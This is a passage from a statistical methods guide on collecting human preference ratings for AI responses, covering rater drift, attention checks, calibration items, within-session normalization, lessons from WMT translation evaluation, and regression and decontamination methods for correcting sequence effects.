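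However, the repeats couldn't detect the largest change, which was between batches, because both showings of a repeated use fell in the same batch. The second annotator found 5.6% of the uses from 2026 papers annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, while the rate stayed flat within each batch. The annotator may have applied a new standard on a new day, or the second batch may have contained more annoying examples. The difference is also only about two standard errors, so it may be due to chance. Placing the same 40 uses in both batches would have helped to separate these explanations. A project that runs over several days needs items repeated across days as well as within each day.

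For numerical ratings, the estimate of drift is the average of the second rating minus the first. Differences in taste cancel because the same person gives both ratings. If the noise has its usual standard deviation of 15 points and taste accounts for half its variance, the difference between two ratings of one response also has a standard deviation of 15 points. With five repeats, the estimate of one participant's drift has a standard error of 6.7 points, too imprecise to be useful. Across 50 participants, the standard error of the average drift is about 1 point, enough to detect an average rise of 3 points.

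A team that gives each participant a separate random order can estimate average drift without repeating any responses. Repeats are most useful when only one person rates each response, or when a few people each rate thousands.

### Remembered repeats

People may recognize a repeated response and try to give it the same rating again, which would hide the drift the repeat was meant to measure. This risk is greater with AI responses than with most material, because a participant may well remember a page about repairing a bicycle 20 minutes after reading it. Repeats within a short session therefore probably understate drift.

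Longer gaps reduce the problem. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), people rated the same items on different scales in sessions about a week or more apart, with a new random order each time. *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2024) measured its annotators' consistency after a two-month gap. But ratings collected weeks apart can't measure drift within a session, because the participant's standards, mood and experience may have changed in the meantime.

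Within a session, the team can put the two showings of a repeated response as far apart as possible and ask participants at the end whether they noticed any repeats. The first showing should come after the first ten or so responses, or the difference between the two ratings will partly reflect how people settled into the scale. The team should decide in advance which of the two ratings to use as preference data. The first is the natural choice, since users normally read an answer once.

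### Deliberately worsened responses

WMT's organizers create attention checks by replacing a run of words in a translation with an equally long run from an unrelated human translation. Each part still reads fluently, so only someone who reads the whole sentence will notice that it makes no sense. A similar check for AI responses could swap in a paragraph from an answer to a different question.

The check compares the participant's ratings of the original and the damaged version. If the damage lowers quality by 40 points, a careful participant with 15 points of noise in each rating scores the damaged version lower 97% of the time. If it lowers quality by only 20 points, the same participant does so 83% of the time, and about half of careful participants would fail at least one of four checks. Someone who moves the slider at random passes each check half the time and passes all four about 6%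 of the time. So the damage should be severe, even if it isn't conspicuous, and a single failure is weak grounds for rejecting a participant.

Severe damage can lower the ratings of the text that follows it. WMT's annotators scored some documents twice, once in the original version and once with several sentences damaged. Knowles and Lo compared the scores of the sentences that were identical in both versions. Sentences before any damage scored about the same both times, but those after it scored 1.9 points lower on average in the damaged document. A contrast effect would have raised their scores instead. Annotators may have lost trust in the whole translation, which is reasonable when every sentence comes from the same system. The pattern didn't appear for English–Japanese or in one of the earlier years.

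Unrelated chatbot answers may influence each other less, but the practical advice from Knowles and Lo still applies. A team should leave the undamaged parts of a check out of its results and keep checks away from the responses it cares about. It should also use few checks. In *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents*, raters scored 209 recordings, including 57 deliberately altered clips that they couldn't identify in advance. That share suited a study of whether judges notice faults, but in a preference project, filling a quarter of the session with damaged items would change the mix that people judge everything else against.

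### Placement and cost

Shared items can come in one block at the start or be scattered through the session. A block gives everyone the same context, so a person's offset on those items mostly reflects how that person rates. It also shows all participants the same range of quality before the real ratings begin, a benefit that Knowles and Lo suggest but couldn't test. However, people rate the block while they are still getting used to the scale, and those ratings can't show how their judgments change later in the session.

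Shared items scattered through a session capture the combined effect of the rater and the session, including any drift, so they are more useful for correcting the ratings around them. The team can divide the session into equal parts and put the same number of shared items at random positions in each. With 20 shared items, the team can roughly check for drift by comparing the first ten with the last ten, a comparison with a standard error of 6.7 points.

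Calibration items take up a larger share of the work when each person rates fewer items. In the WMT data, the median English–Chinese annotator scored about 3,600 segments besides the calibration set, so 100 shared segments were 3% of the work. For English–Japanese, the median was about 800, and the share was 11%. Adding 20 shared items to a single session of 40 responses makes them a third of all ratings and lengthens a 27-minute session to about 40 minutes. The extra time costs $2.70 per participant at the $12 an hour that Broukhim and colleagues paid, and nearly $8 at the $35 an hour that contractors earned in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026).

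When several people rate each response anyway, the team can link sessions without dedicated calibration items. Suppose three people rate every response, and the team assigns responses so that each participant overlaps with many others. The team can then compare a participant's 40 ratings with 80 ratings of the same responses by other people. If personal offsets typically differ by 13 points, the standard error of the participant's offset is about 3.2 points, slightly better than with 20 dedicated items, and no extra ratings are needed. The two responses to a prompt should still stay together, so the team should distribute whole prompts rather than individual responses.

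### Whose standard the reference values represent

If the correction is a simple offset and every session contains the same shared items, raising all the reference values by 10 points raises every corrected rating by 10 and leaves comparisons between them unchanged. This weakens the reasonable objection that reference values look like correct answers and make one group's taste everyone's standard.

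The choice of items matters more. Suppose a participant likes chatty answers and rates them 20 points above their reference values, but agrees with everyone else about formal ones. If all the shared items are chatty, the participant seems to have an offset of 20. When the team subtracts 20 points from every rating in that session, the formal answers end up 20 points too low compared with answers from other sessions. A set with equal numbers of chatty and formal items would give an offset of 10, leaving chatty answers 10 points too high and formal ones 10 points too low. Calculating the offset separately for each style would show that the participant prefers chatty answers and doesn't rate everything generously.

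Choosing only items that earlier raters agreed on, as Licht and colleagues did, makes the offset more precise. But it leaves out the responses on which groups of people differ most, so participants who agree on the shared items may still disagree on the rest.

The objection is strongest when a team uses calibration items to decide who may take part. Knowles and Lo recommend screening annotators this way but warn that selecting people whose scores agree could remove legitimate differences, such as those between speakers of different dialects. For preference data, a safer rule is to exclude people who fail attention checks or read the slider backward, and to keep careful readers who disagree with the others.

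## Normalizing ratings within a session

Many projects have no calibration items, so they rescale each session's ratings using the session's own average and spread. This per-session normalization needs no extra ratings, and a team can apply it after collecting the ratings. It helps when every session contains responses of similar quality, but it can reverse correct preferences when some sessions contain better responses than others.

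### Four ways to rescale a session

Centering subtracts the session's average, m, from each rating, x:

centered rating = x − m.

A z-score also divides by the session's standard deviation, s:

z = (x − m) / s.

A response with a z-score of +1 is one standard deviation above the average of its session. Ranks go further and keep only the order. In a session of n responses,

rank score = (number rated lower + half the number tied with it) / (n − 1),

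which runs from 0 for the lowest-rated response to 1 for the highest. The last method removes a linear trend. The team fits a straight line to the ratings in the order they were given, with a slope of b points per position, and calculates

detrended rating = x − b × (position − average position).

| Method | What it removes | What it assumes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centering | Session offset | Equal average quality in every session | Differences in how widely people use the scale |
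| z-scores | Offset and spread | Equal average and equal spread of quality | Bunching of ratings at particular points |
| Ranks | Offset, spread and bunching | The same distribution of quality in every session | The order, including any mistakes in it |
| Trend removal | Steady drift | No link between quality and position | The offset, and any drift that isn't a straight line |

Centering, z-scoring or ranking one person's ratings within a session doesn't change which of two responses has the higher rating, so the preference label for that pair stays the same. These methods matter when the two ratings come from different sessions, when the size of the gap between them counts, or when a team averages several people's ratings.

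Converting ratings to z-scores before averaging them can change which response wins. Suppose one person rates response A 90 and response B 30, in a session with a standard deviation of 30. Two others each rate A 60 and B 70, in sessions with a standard deviation of 8. The raw averages favor A, 70 to 57. In z-scores, the first person prefers A by 2 and the others prefer B by 1.25 each, so B has the higher average. This may be an improvement if the first person tends to use the whole slider, but it isn't if that person found a serious error in B.

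Removing a trend can change labels within a session. If a participant gets stricter by 0.1 points per response, a 68 in position 35 is equivalent to a 71 in position 5, so it ranks above a 70 in position 5. However, one session is far too short to estimate the slope. If ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, the estimated change from the first of 40 responses to the last has a standard error of about 13 points, several times larger than any average drift described earlier. With 50 participants who each see a separate random order, the standard error of a shared slope is about 2 points over the session, so a team that wants to remove drift should estimate one slope for all participants.

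A few extreme ratings can also distort the mean. Knowles and Lo suggest the median and the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the ratings) as an alternative to the mean and standard deviation. Adding a rating of 0 to ratings of 80, 70 and 60 lowers the mean from 70 to 52.5 but the median only from 70 to 65.

### Why the previous response still matters

None of the four methods removes contrast or assimilation. In an earlier example, the preceding answers changed the ratings of responses A and B from 70 and 60 to 65 and 63. If the session's average is 60 and its standard deviation is 25, the z-scores are 0.20 and 0.12, but without the context effects they would have been 0.40 and 0. A's lead is a fifth of its proper size both before and after normalization.

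If the context effects had put B ahead, centering, z-scores and ranks would all have kept B ahead. Removing a trend doesn't help either, because in a random order a strong response is as likely to precede an early item as a late one. Centering and z-scores adjust every rating in the session in the same way, whereas each response affects only the next one or two ratings. The team has to use the record of what came before each response to correct for that effect. Centering makes this correction slightly harder, because it creates a small artificial negative correlation between successive ratings.

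### The same six ratings in two situations

Suppose a participant rates three responses 80, 70 and 60 in one session and three others 50, 40 and 30 in another. The averages are 70 and 40, and both standard deviations are 10, so the z-scores are +1, 0 and −1 in each session. The response rated 50 therefore gets a higher z-score (+1) than the response rated 60 (−1).

Suppose the participant was equally strict both times and the second set really is worse. Then the response rated 60 is better than the one rated 50, as the raw ratings indicate, but the z-scores rank them in the opposite order.

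Now suppose the two sets are equally good, but the participant was 30 points harsher in the second session. The response rated 50 would have received 80 in the first session, so it is the better of the two. The raw ratings rank the two responses in the wrong order, and the z-scores correct this.

Across all nine pairs that combine one response from each session, the response from the first set always has the higher raw rating. Its z-score is higher in three pairs, lower in three and tied in three. The z-scores are exactly right in the second situation, but in the first, z-scoring replaces nine correct preferences with three correct ones, three ties and three reversals.

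Apart from noise and context effects, a session's average rating is the average quality of its responses plus the session offset, and nobody can separate the two from the ratings alone. An average of 40 could mean a quality of 40 and no offset, a quality of 70 and an offset of −30, or anything in between. Collecting more ratings in the same way only makes the average more precise. Knowles (2021), in *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT*, adds that when two annotators score different translations, the one with the higher average may be the stricter of the two.

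Random assignment supplies the missing information because it makes the expected quality of both sets equal. A team can rely on it more when each session has more responses. If quality has a standard deviation of 20 points and noise has a standard deviation of 15, ratings within a session have a standard deviation of 25. The difference between the averages of two random sets of three responses then has a standard deviation of about 20 points by chance alone, so a gap of 30 is weak evidence of harshness. With 40 responses in each session, that standard deviation falls below 6 points, and a gap of 30 must come almost entirely from the participant.

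Even without random assignment, shared items can show whether ratings fell in the second session because the responses were worse or because the rater was harsher. If a response that appears in both sessions gets about 70 each time, the second set is worse, but if it drops from 70 to 40, the rater was harsher in the second session. One item could mislead, since two noisy ratings of it differ by about 21 points. With five items, the standard error of the average difference falls to 9.5, so a 30-point difference would stand out.

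The context effects that range-frequency theory describes make the first situation worse. In the earlier example, a middling response scored 62 in a mostly weak session and 38 in a mostly strong one. If those sessions average 45 and 55, centering turns the two ratings into +17 and −17. Participants in the strong session had already rated the response lower because the others were better, and centering lowers it further, which increases the error from 24 points to 34.

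### What z-scores did to the rankings at WMT

WMT, the translation competition described earlier, ranked systems by their average z-scores in the years Knowles studied, 2018 to 2020. Annotators scored translations in batches of about 100, and the organizers sometimes standardized each batch's scores separately.

Knowles illustrates the danger with a batch of four translations. If the raw scores are 25, 50, 50 and 75, a score of 50 becomes a z-score of 0. If a very bad translation replaces one of the middling ones, making the scores 0, 25, 50 and 75, the 50 becomes +0.39. In a batch with scores of 25, 50, 75 and 100, the 50 becomes −0.39.

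This could easily happen. WMT calculated each annotator's mean and standard deviation from all of their scores, including those for deliberately damaged translations, and removed the damaged translations from the results afterward. In 2018, the share of annotators who had scored any of the human translations used as quality checks ranged from 5% to 99% across languages. Teams that center ratings within a session should leave attention checks out of the average, or at least give every annotator the same number of checks.

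The mix of systems in a batch mattered more after WMT began in 2019 to show annotators whole documents in some evaluations. Nearly every annotator had scored every system when batches contained separate sentences, but batches of whole documents didn't have room for all the systems. In the English–Lithuanian evaluation of 2019, one system appeared in 51 batches but shared only 23 to 31 of them with any particular competitor.

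Knowles then recalculated the rankings after deleting some of the data. If z-scores removed only differences between annotators, deleting one system would shift the other systems' scores but not change their order. The table shows how many rankings had remaining systems that changed places.

| Deleted from the data | Separate sentences (21 rankings) | Whole documents (25 rankings) |
|---|---|---|
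| Human translations | 4 | 18 |
| Lowest-ranked system | 4 | 18 |
| Highest-ranked system | 0 | 17 |

Deleting a system moved the average of every batch by a similar amount when the items were separate sentences. When they were whole documents, it moved only some averages, and systems rose or fell depending on which other systems had been in their batches.

Deleting one system doesn't change another's raw scores, so plain averages of those scores would have passed this test perfectly. The reordering came entirely from the normalization. The raw averages aren't necessarily more accurate, though, because they still reflect each annotator's severity and any contrast with the deleted translations, which annotators had already seen.

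Many of the changes were small, such as two nearly equal systems swapping places. But deleting the human translations changed which groups of systems counted as significantly different in 12 of the 25 document rankings, compared with 1 of the 21 sentence rankings.

The most striking case is English–German in 2020, where Knowles lowered only the human translations' scores, as if worse translations had taken their place, and left the scores of two systems, AFRL and PROMT_NMT, unchanged. In the original ranking, AFRL was slightly ahead of PROMT_NMT, but not significantly. Dividing the human translations' scores by 1.25 or 1.5 put AFRL significantly ahead. Dividing them by 2 put PROMT_NMT significantly ahead, and with divisors of 4 or 10, PROMT_NMT was still ahead, but not significantly.

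Some of the instability came from the choice of documents, so rescaling annotators' ratings could not have fixed it. The scored samples often contained different documents for different systems, and some documents are harder to translate than others. *Data Sampling and (In)stability in Machine Translation Evaluation* (Lo and Knowles, 2023) used automatic measures in place of annotators, which removed differences in mood and severity. According to one of these measures, COMET-20, the whole-document samples that WMT had used ranked the systems differently from the full test set in 26 of 35 evaluations. With the paper's own sampling method, this happened in 18 evaluations in a typical run. That method takes a proportionate excerpt from every document and uses the same excerpts for every system, so it isn't clear which of the two changes helped more.

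### What WMT has done since

In 2022, WMT introduced the calibration sets described earlier and also tried to have annotators score all systems on the same passages. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that every annotator for a language now completes the same control task, which the organizers can use to estimate each annotator's severity and reliability. The official score, however, is a plain average of the passage scores. To test whether one system is better than another, the organizers use a paired test, which compares the two on the same passages.

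A plain average is fair to the systems if strict and lenient annotators are spread evenly over them. This is easiest to arrange with few annotators. One person did all the Czech–German scoring in 2025, so there were no differences between annotators to remove. English–Japanese had 40 annotators, whose scores on the control task correlated at only 0.28. A system could still get an unfairly low average if its translations went to the strictest annotators, and the control task can be used to check for this.

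*Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) relies on the layout of the task instead. Annotators see several translations of a document on one screen, chosen at random from ten systems, and score each from 0 to 100. When each screen showed three translations, scores on the same screen differed by 12.9 points on average, and scores on different screens by 17.8. This gap could arise because an annotator's severity shifts from screen to screen, or because annotators give similar scores to translations they see together. A stronger competitor on the screen lowered a translation's score by about half a point on average. The best and worst systems were about 19 points apart, so Zouhar and colleagues consider this bias negligible and rank the systems by raw averages.

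The choice between raw scores and z-scores also changes results outside the official competition. *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025) found that the two methods produced different rankings, especially when crowdworkers could hear the translations as well as read them. With z-scores, a human translation that should have come first came last, both with and without audio. The study attributes this to workers' difficulty in telling human and machine translations apart, which rescaling cannot fix.

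### Shrinking small sessions toward the overall mean

A short session's average is an unreliable estimate of its offset. Knowles and Lo found that annotators' averages over all their work were often close to their averages on the calibration set, but single-batch averages varied much more. They warn that when someone completes only one batch, the average may reflect what happened to be in it.

The remedy is to subtract only part of the session's deviation from the overall mean, M:

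adjusted rating = x − k × (m − M), where k = V / (V + S²/n).

Here V is the variance of the true session offsets, and S² is the variance of ratings within a session. This correction is partial, like the one for shared items, but its error term is larger. The responses differ between sessions, so S² includes differences in their quality as well as the noise that affects ratings of shared items.

With the figures above, S is 25. The table shows the typical error that remains in a session's offset if true offsets have a standard deviation of 13 points, as in earlier examples. It assumes random assignment.

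| Responses in the session | No correction | Full centering | Partial correction | Share subtracted (k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13.0 | 14.4 | 9.7 | 45% |
| 10 | 13.0 | 7.9 | 6.8 | 73% |
| 40 | 13.0 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 92% |

Subtracting the full session mean makes ratings less accurate when a session has only three responses. It helps when the number of responses exceeds the variance of ratings within a session divided by the variance of session offsets (S²/V), which is about 4 here. If the offsets have a standard deviation of only 5 points, the threshold is 25 responses, and in a session of 40 the best correction subtracts 62% of the mean.

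A team can estimate V by taking the variance of the session averages and subtracting S²/n. If sessions of 40 have averages with a standard deviation of 13.6 points, V is 13.6² − 15.6, or about 169, which is 13². This works only with random assignment, because otherwise V also includes real differences in quality, and the formula will remove most of them.

Standard deviations are unreliable in short sessions too. For roughly bell-shaped ratings, the estimate is typically off by about 50% with three ratings, 24% with ten and 11% with 40. It is safer to divide a short session's ratings by a standard deviation pooled over many sessions, or not to divide at all.

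Partial correction is a compromise, and it doesn't settle how to order the 60 and the 50 in the six-rating example. The overall mean there is 55, so the sessions deviate by +15 and −15. With k at 45%, the 60 becomes 53 and the 50 becomes 57, which reverses their order. If the team expects offsets of only 5 points, k is 11%, the ratings become 58 and 52, and the order stays the same. The order therefore depends on how much the team thinks severity varies between people.

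### Which pairs each method keeps

Suppose a team has answers from an old and a new model to 1,000 prompts, and the new answer is always 10 points better. The team divides the 2,000 answers into 50 sessions of 40, each with a different participant. Noise and offsets have standard deviations of 15 and 13 points, as before. If the team shuffles the answers individually, only about 20 of the 1,000 pairs have both answers in the same session. If it puts the two models' answers in separate sessions, none do. The table shows how many pairs each method can label and how often the better answer scores higher.

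| Method | Answers shuffled individually | Sessions separated by model |
|---|---|---|
| Raw ratings | 1,000 pairs, 64% correct | 1,000 pairs, 64% correct |
| Full centering | 1,000 pairs, 68% correct | 1,000 pairs, 50% correct |
| Partial correction | 1,000 pairs, 68% correct | 1,000 pairs, 52% correct |
| Correction by ten shared items | 1,000 pairs, 67% correct | 1,000 pairs, 67% correct |
| Pairs from one session only | About 20 pairs, 68% correct | No pairs |

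Centering recovers nearly everything lost to personal offsets when responses are assigned to raters at random. But if each session contains only one model's responses, centering removes the new model's entire advantage, and the resulting labels are no better than chance, even with more participants. The figures for raw ratings and shared items in that column are optimistic because they don't account for range-frequency effects.

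The poor result in the last row comes entirely from how the team divided the work. If the team shuffles whole prompts instead of individual answers, each session contains both answers to 20 prompts. The two answers in each of the 1,000 pairs are then rated in the same session, the better answer wins 68% of the time, and the ratings need no normalization. The team loses nothing by not comparing answers across sessions, because a reward model learns only from differences between answers to the same prompt.

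Results from translation support this order of priorities. Riley and colleagues compared several kinds of normalization in simulated studies that assigned items to annotators largely at random. When one annotator scored all the translations of a document and everyone had an equal share of the work, z-scores made the rankings only modestly more repeatable. They helped much more when workloads were very unequal or when different annotators scored translations of the same document. For English–Chinese, z-scores could make up entirely for not giving all of a document's translations to one annotator. Riley and colleagues therefore recommend z-scores only weakly. They also point out that a more repeatable ranking isn't necessarily closer to the truth. A normalization can be perfectly repeatable and still depend on the mix, as it does with WMT's document batches.

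A team that wants scores for whole models as well as preference pairs can center within each prompt, subtracting a rater's average score for the prompt from each of that rater's scores for it. This would suit *ELQA* (2022), in which raters scored five answers to each question about English. *ELQA* converted each rater's scores to z-scores, a calculation that, according to its appendix, ignores which answers belong to the same question. Centering within each question would remove the rater's severity and the question's difficulty together. It requires every rater to have scored the same set of models on each question, but it doesn't require sessions to be equally good.

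### Choosing a method

The choice depends first on whether the two ratings come from the same session, and then on how the team assigned the responses.

| Source of the two ratings | What to do |
|---|---|
| Same person, same session | Use the raw ratings |
| Different sessions, random assignment, about 40 responses each | Center, subtracting the share k |
| Different sessions, random assignment, ten responses or fewer | Subtract the smaller k, and don't divide by the session's own standard deviation |
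| Different sessions, no random assignment, at least ten shared items | Correct with the shared items |
| Different sessions, no random assignment, fewer shared items or none | Leave the pair out |

"Random assignment" has to mean that chance decided which responses went into each session. Shuffling the order within a session isn't enough. The cutoffs of 10 and 40 are rough and depend on the assumed noise and offsets, so a team with steadier raters could use fewer shared items.

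Forty randomly assigned responses give about as precise an estimate of a session's offset as 14 shared items do. If a team has both random assignment and ten shared items, the two estimates should usually agree to within about 12 points. If they differ by more than that in many sessions, the assignment probably wasn't as random as the team believed, and the estimate from the shared items is safer to use.

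## Statistical models that detect and correct sequence effects

A regression can estimate how one response influences the rating of the next and subtract that influence, provided that participants saw the responses in different random orders and the team recorded those orders. Rescaling the ratings can't remove this influence. But the regression estimates are easy to get wrong, because ordinary differences between sessions can look exactly like contrast or assimilation.

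### Building the regression

Suppose 50 participants rate the same 40 responses, each in a separate random order. The simplest model is rating = quality + error, which makes a response's quality its average rating. Adding a session offset allows for strict and generous participants, and adding a position term allows for drift. Two more terms describe what came just before:

rating = quality + session offset + p × position + c × previous rating + d × previous quality + error.

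The team measures position from the middle of the session, and the previous rating and previous quality as differences from the overall average. The first response has no predecessor, so the team either leaves it out or gives it its own term.

The table works through one rating of 72.

| Term | What it measures | Example | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session offset | Generosity of the whole session | 5 points above average | +5 |
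| Position | Drift | 0.1 per place, 10 places past the middle | +1 |
| Previous rating | Pull toward the last number given | c = 0.1, last rating 30 above average | +3 |
| Previous quality | Push away from the last response | d = −0.2, last response 20 above average | −4 |

The shifts add up to 5, so the corrected rating is 67. For two adjacent responses, the shifts in the first two rows largely cancel, so the last two rows matter most for preference pairs, though they are also the hardest to estimate.

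The regression needs both of those rows because the pull and the push can offset each other, as in the earlier example of three participants. Suppose the pull is 0.2, the push is −0.2, and the standard deviations are 20 points for quality and 15 for noise. A regression with only the previous rating then estimates the pull at about 0.07 instead of 0.2.

Even with both terms, the team has to use other people's average rating of the previous response because it doesn't know the response's true quality. The full regression gives a pull of about 0.16 and a push of −0.13 if that average comes from three people, and 0.18 and −0.17 if it comes from ten. Corrections based on these estimates will be too small, which is safer than overcorrecting.

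Differences in taste also cause a problem, because the regression includes only the average opinion of the previous response. If a participant loved a response that most people found ordinary, and the next one disappointed them by comparison, the regression will count this as a weaker pull from the previous rating instead of as contrast. Pombo and colleagues avoided this by using each participant's own earlier rating of the same image, but few teams can have everything rated twice.

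### Lenient sessions look like assimilation

A generous participant gives one high rating after another. When ratings from many people are pooled, high ratings therefore tend to follow high ratings, even if nobody's previous rating influenced their next one.

Session offsets of 13 points and a spread of 25 points within sessions, as in the earlier examples, give successive ratings a correlation of 13² / (13² + 25²), or 0.21. That is as large as the pull in the experiments on faces. Adding the previous response's quality to the regression makes the false pull larger. A previous rating above what the response deserved suggests a generous participant, so the regression estimates a coefficient of 0.43 on the previous rating (a pull) and −0.43 on the previous response's quality (a push) when neither effect exists.

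Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), in *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, found that asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires tended to alternate their decisions for reasons unrelated to the merits of the cases. In their slides on this work, they point out that a decision-maker's general tendency to say yes, whether fixed or slowly changing, biases the coefficient on the previous decision upward. They were looking for a negative coefficient, so this bias made the effect harder to detect and makes their finding more convincing. In a study looking for assimilation, which would produce a positive coefficient, the same bias could be mistaken for the effect.

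### Centering looks like contrast

The obvious fix is to subtract each session's average before running the regression. This removes the false assimilation but creates a small false contrast.

Take a session with ratings of 80, 70 and 60, which become +10, 0 and −10 after centering. Anyone who draws one of these at random and finds +10 knows that the other two average −5. In general, the centered ratings in a session of T responses add up to zero, so the variance of their sum is zero too. If each has variance v and each pair has covariance k, then

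T × v + T(T − 1) × k = 0, so k / v = −1 / (T − 1).

In a randomly ordered session, adjacent ratings have the same expected correlation as any other pair, which is −0.05 with 20 ratings and −0.03 with 40. An effect of 0.03, the size Mathur and colleagues found among careful translation raters, would appear as about −0.02 in sessions of 20. A team might conclude that its raters show slight contrast when they actually show slight assimilation. Mathur and colleagues' estimate is fairly safe from this error because, with 100 translations in a set, the error is at most about 0.01.

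Giving each session its own free offset in the regression amounts to centering and has the same problem. A mixed-effects model is better because it doesn't force each session's adjusted ratings to sum to zero. It treats the offsets as draws from a normal distribution and estimates how widely they vary. It assumes that the offsets are roughly normal and stay steady within a session, so a participant who becomes stricter halfway through will still produce some false assimilation.

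### Comparing the data with shuffled sessions

A permutation test accounts for both the differences between sessions and the effect of centering. The team runs its regression on the real order, then shuffles the ratings within each session, keeping each rating attached to its response. It works out each rating's new predecessor and runs the same regression again. A thousand shuffles give the range of coefficients to expect from these participants and ratings if order made no difference.

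Suppose the real sessions of 20 give a correlation of −0.02 and the shuffled ones average −0.05. The best estimate of the true effect is the difference, +0.03. The spread of the shuffled results shows whether chance could explain this difference. With 50 sessions, the spread would be about 0.03, so chance could easily produce a difference that large. With 500 sessions, the spread would be about 0.01. Including response quality in the regression reduces the spread by about 40%, since much of the variation in ratings comes from the responses.

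Each shuffle has to produce a complete new order, and the team takes each rating and the one before it from that order. If the team drew the preceding ratings separately, it could pair a rating with itself. The shuffle that Vinson and colleagues used on online reviews has this weakness, as mentioned earlier.

The shuffled orders must also have the same constraints as the original ones. If the two responses to a prompt always appeared together, they must stay together in the shuffled data. Otherwise, the similarity between two answers to the same prompt will look like assimilation.

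Drift is harder to rule out because it also makes neighboring ratings similar, and shuffling the whole session destroys that similarity. Shuffling within blocks of ten ratings keeps most of the drift in the shuffled data. If an effect found with the full shuffle disappears with the block shuffle, it was probably drift.

### The same kind of regression on AI judges

The most thorough recent test of such a statistical model used AI systems as raters. *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (Li and Ding, 2026) had three AI models accept or reject the same 30 research proposals in 200 random orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of the proposals that followed a rejection and 66.6% of those that followed an acceptance. That gap probably understates the effect of the previous decision, because Gemini was also more lenient in some batches than in others, which makes acceptances more likely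 to follow acceptances.

For yes-or-no answers, the regression predicts the log-odds of a yes, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of yes to the chance of no. Li and Ding's version has terms for the proposal, the batch, the first position and up to three previous decisions. The immediately preceding decision had a negative coefficient for all three judges. Gemini's decisions depended on no earlier ones, while modeling GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 required all three previous decisions. On 100 new batches, 34 of 36 observed frequencies, such as how often a yes followed a no, fell within the model's 95% prediction intervals.

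A fairly simple regression can describe a sequence of judgments well. But it leaves out the previous proposal's quality, so it can't distinguish judges who contrast each proposal with the last from judges who just alternate their answers.

Li and Ding then simulated how much the correction helps in finding the best of six items. In one setting, where the first position differed sharply from the rest, simple averages over 18 random orders picked the best item 48.1% of the time. The regression raised this to 50.9%, and balanced Latin squares without any correction raised it to 51.2%. In a second setting, where positions differed little, neither method helped noticeably. Balancing the order can evidently help as much as correcting for it afterward, and it doesn't depend on the model being right.

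Li and Ding found a larger problem when comparing two groups of items by their share of yes answers. If one group has items with log-odds of −3 and 1, and the other has items with log-odds of −1 and −1, both groups average −1. But their acceptance rates are 39% and 27%, because the conversion from log-odds to probability is curved. In a simulation of two such groups, a test on simple averages wrongly reported a difference in average quality 18% of the time with 30 batches and 55% of the time with 150. The standard test from the regression had an error rate close to the intended 5%.

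The simple average is right for a team that wants to know which model's answers people accept more often (39% versus 27%), and wrong only for a team that cares about average quality on the log-odds scale. Most of the problem comes from the curve rather than from order, so it would remain even if the judges forgot each item immediately.

### A correction that could remove real differences

Mertens and colleagues provide the closest example of a correction applied to human ratings of AI responses. Their workers rated responses first in a fixed order and later in random orders. The researchers fitted a regression with terms for each position, for the switch to random order, and for how the position effects differed between the two periods. They then used its estimates to adjust the fixed-order ratings.

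The published formula adds the period difference and the fixed-order position effect to each rating. As printed, this would double the position effect instead of removing it. Adding the change in the position effect would do what the accompanying text describes, so the formula may contain a misprint.

Even the corrected version is risky if the fixed order always put the same AI model in the same position. The average rating in third position then reflects both the position and the quality of the model that was always there. Random orders spread every model over every position, so adjusting the fixed-order average for third position to match the random-order average would remove the third model's real advantage as well as any position effect. The team would do better to compare each model's average between the two periods.

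Mertens and colleagues also reapplied their cutoff of 7 for acceptable responses after the adjustment, which raises the same problem with cutoffs as the calibrated translation scores did.

### Learning the correction from known answers

All these regressions must estimate quality from the same kind of ratings they are meant to correct. Mozer, Pashler and colleagues avoided this in *Improving Human Judgments by Decontaminating Sequential Dependencies* (2010) by asking people to judge the gap between two dots. Because the researchers knew the real gap, they could measure how far off each rating was and check whether a correction brought it closer. They ran two experiments with 76 participants each.

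Their main tool was a conditional random field, which estimates a whole sequence of hidden values together. Here it estimates the true gaps from the ratings. It scores each possible sequence of gaps by how well each gap fits its own rating and the ratings and gaps around it, then selects the sequence with the highest total.

Suppose a participant gives a rating of 6 right after a 9. If gaps with that rating history were usually closer to 7 in the training data, the model shifts its estimate toward 7. It also treats the true value of the previous gap as uncertain. Because its estimate of one gap affects its estimate of the next, the model estimates the gaps together instead of correcting the ratings one at a time.

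Removing overall bias, such as a general habit of overestimating the gaps, reduced the error by 14.8% in the first experiment and 11.1% in the second. Removing sequence effects as well reduced it by only a further 5.0% and 4.1%.

Only the smaller gain matters for preference pairs, because removing overall bias, like centering, doesn't change which of two responses wins. In the running example, cutting 15 points of noise by 5% would raise the better response's chance of winning from 68% to 69%.

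The gain is about what we would expect from a moderate sequence effect. If the previous rating pulls the next one with a coefficient of 0.2, and ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, the pull adds 5 points of scatter. Because variances add, combining this with 15 points of ordinary noise gives a total error of 15.8 points. Removing the pull would cut the error to 15 points, a 5% reduction. With a coefficient of 0.03, the reduction would be about 0.1%.

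AI responses have no known true quality scores to train on, so a team can't use the 2010 method directly. *An Unsupervised Decontamination Procedure for Improving the Reliability of Human Judgments* (Mozer, Link and Pashler, 2011) describes a procedure that needs only the ratings and the identity of each item. It starts with a rough guess at people's impressions and uses this guess to estimate how earlier judgments affect later ones. It then removes that effect to get a better guess, and repeats the cycle.

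The paper reports that the procedure gave significantly better estimates of raters' impressions when people judged the gaps between dots, the appeal of films based on their advertisements, and the morality of actions. Rating films and actions is closer to rating AI responses than rating dots is. However, without known answers, the procedure can distinguish a real liking from a carried-over high rating only by assuming that carryover follows the same pattern throughout.

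### Rebuilding the order by insertion

The methods so far correct mostly for the influence of the previous one or two items. *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* instead corrects for participants' lack of a standard at the start. It uses the rating rule described earlier, in which a response in position t that ranks r-th from the bottom so far gets a score of r/(t + 1).

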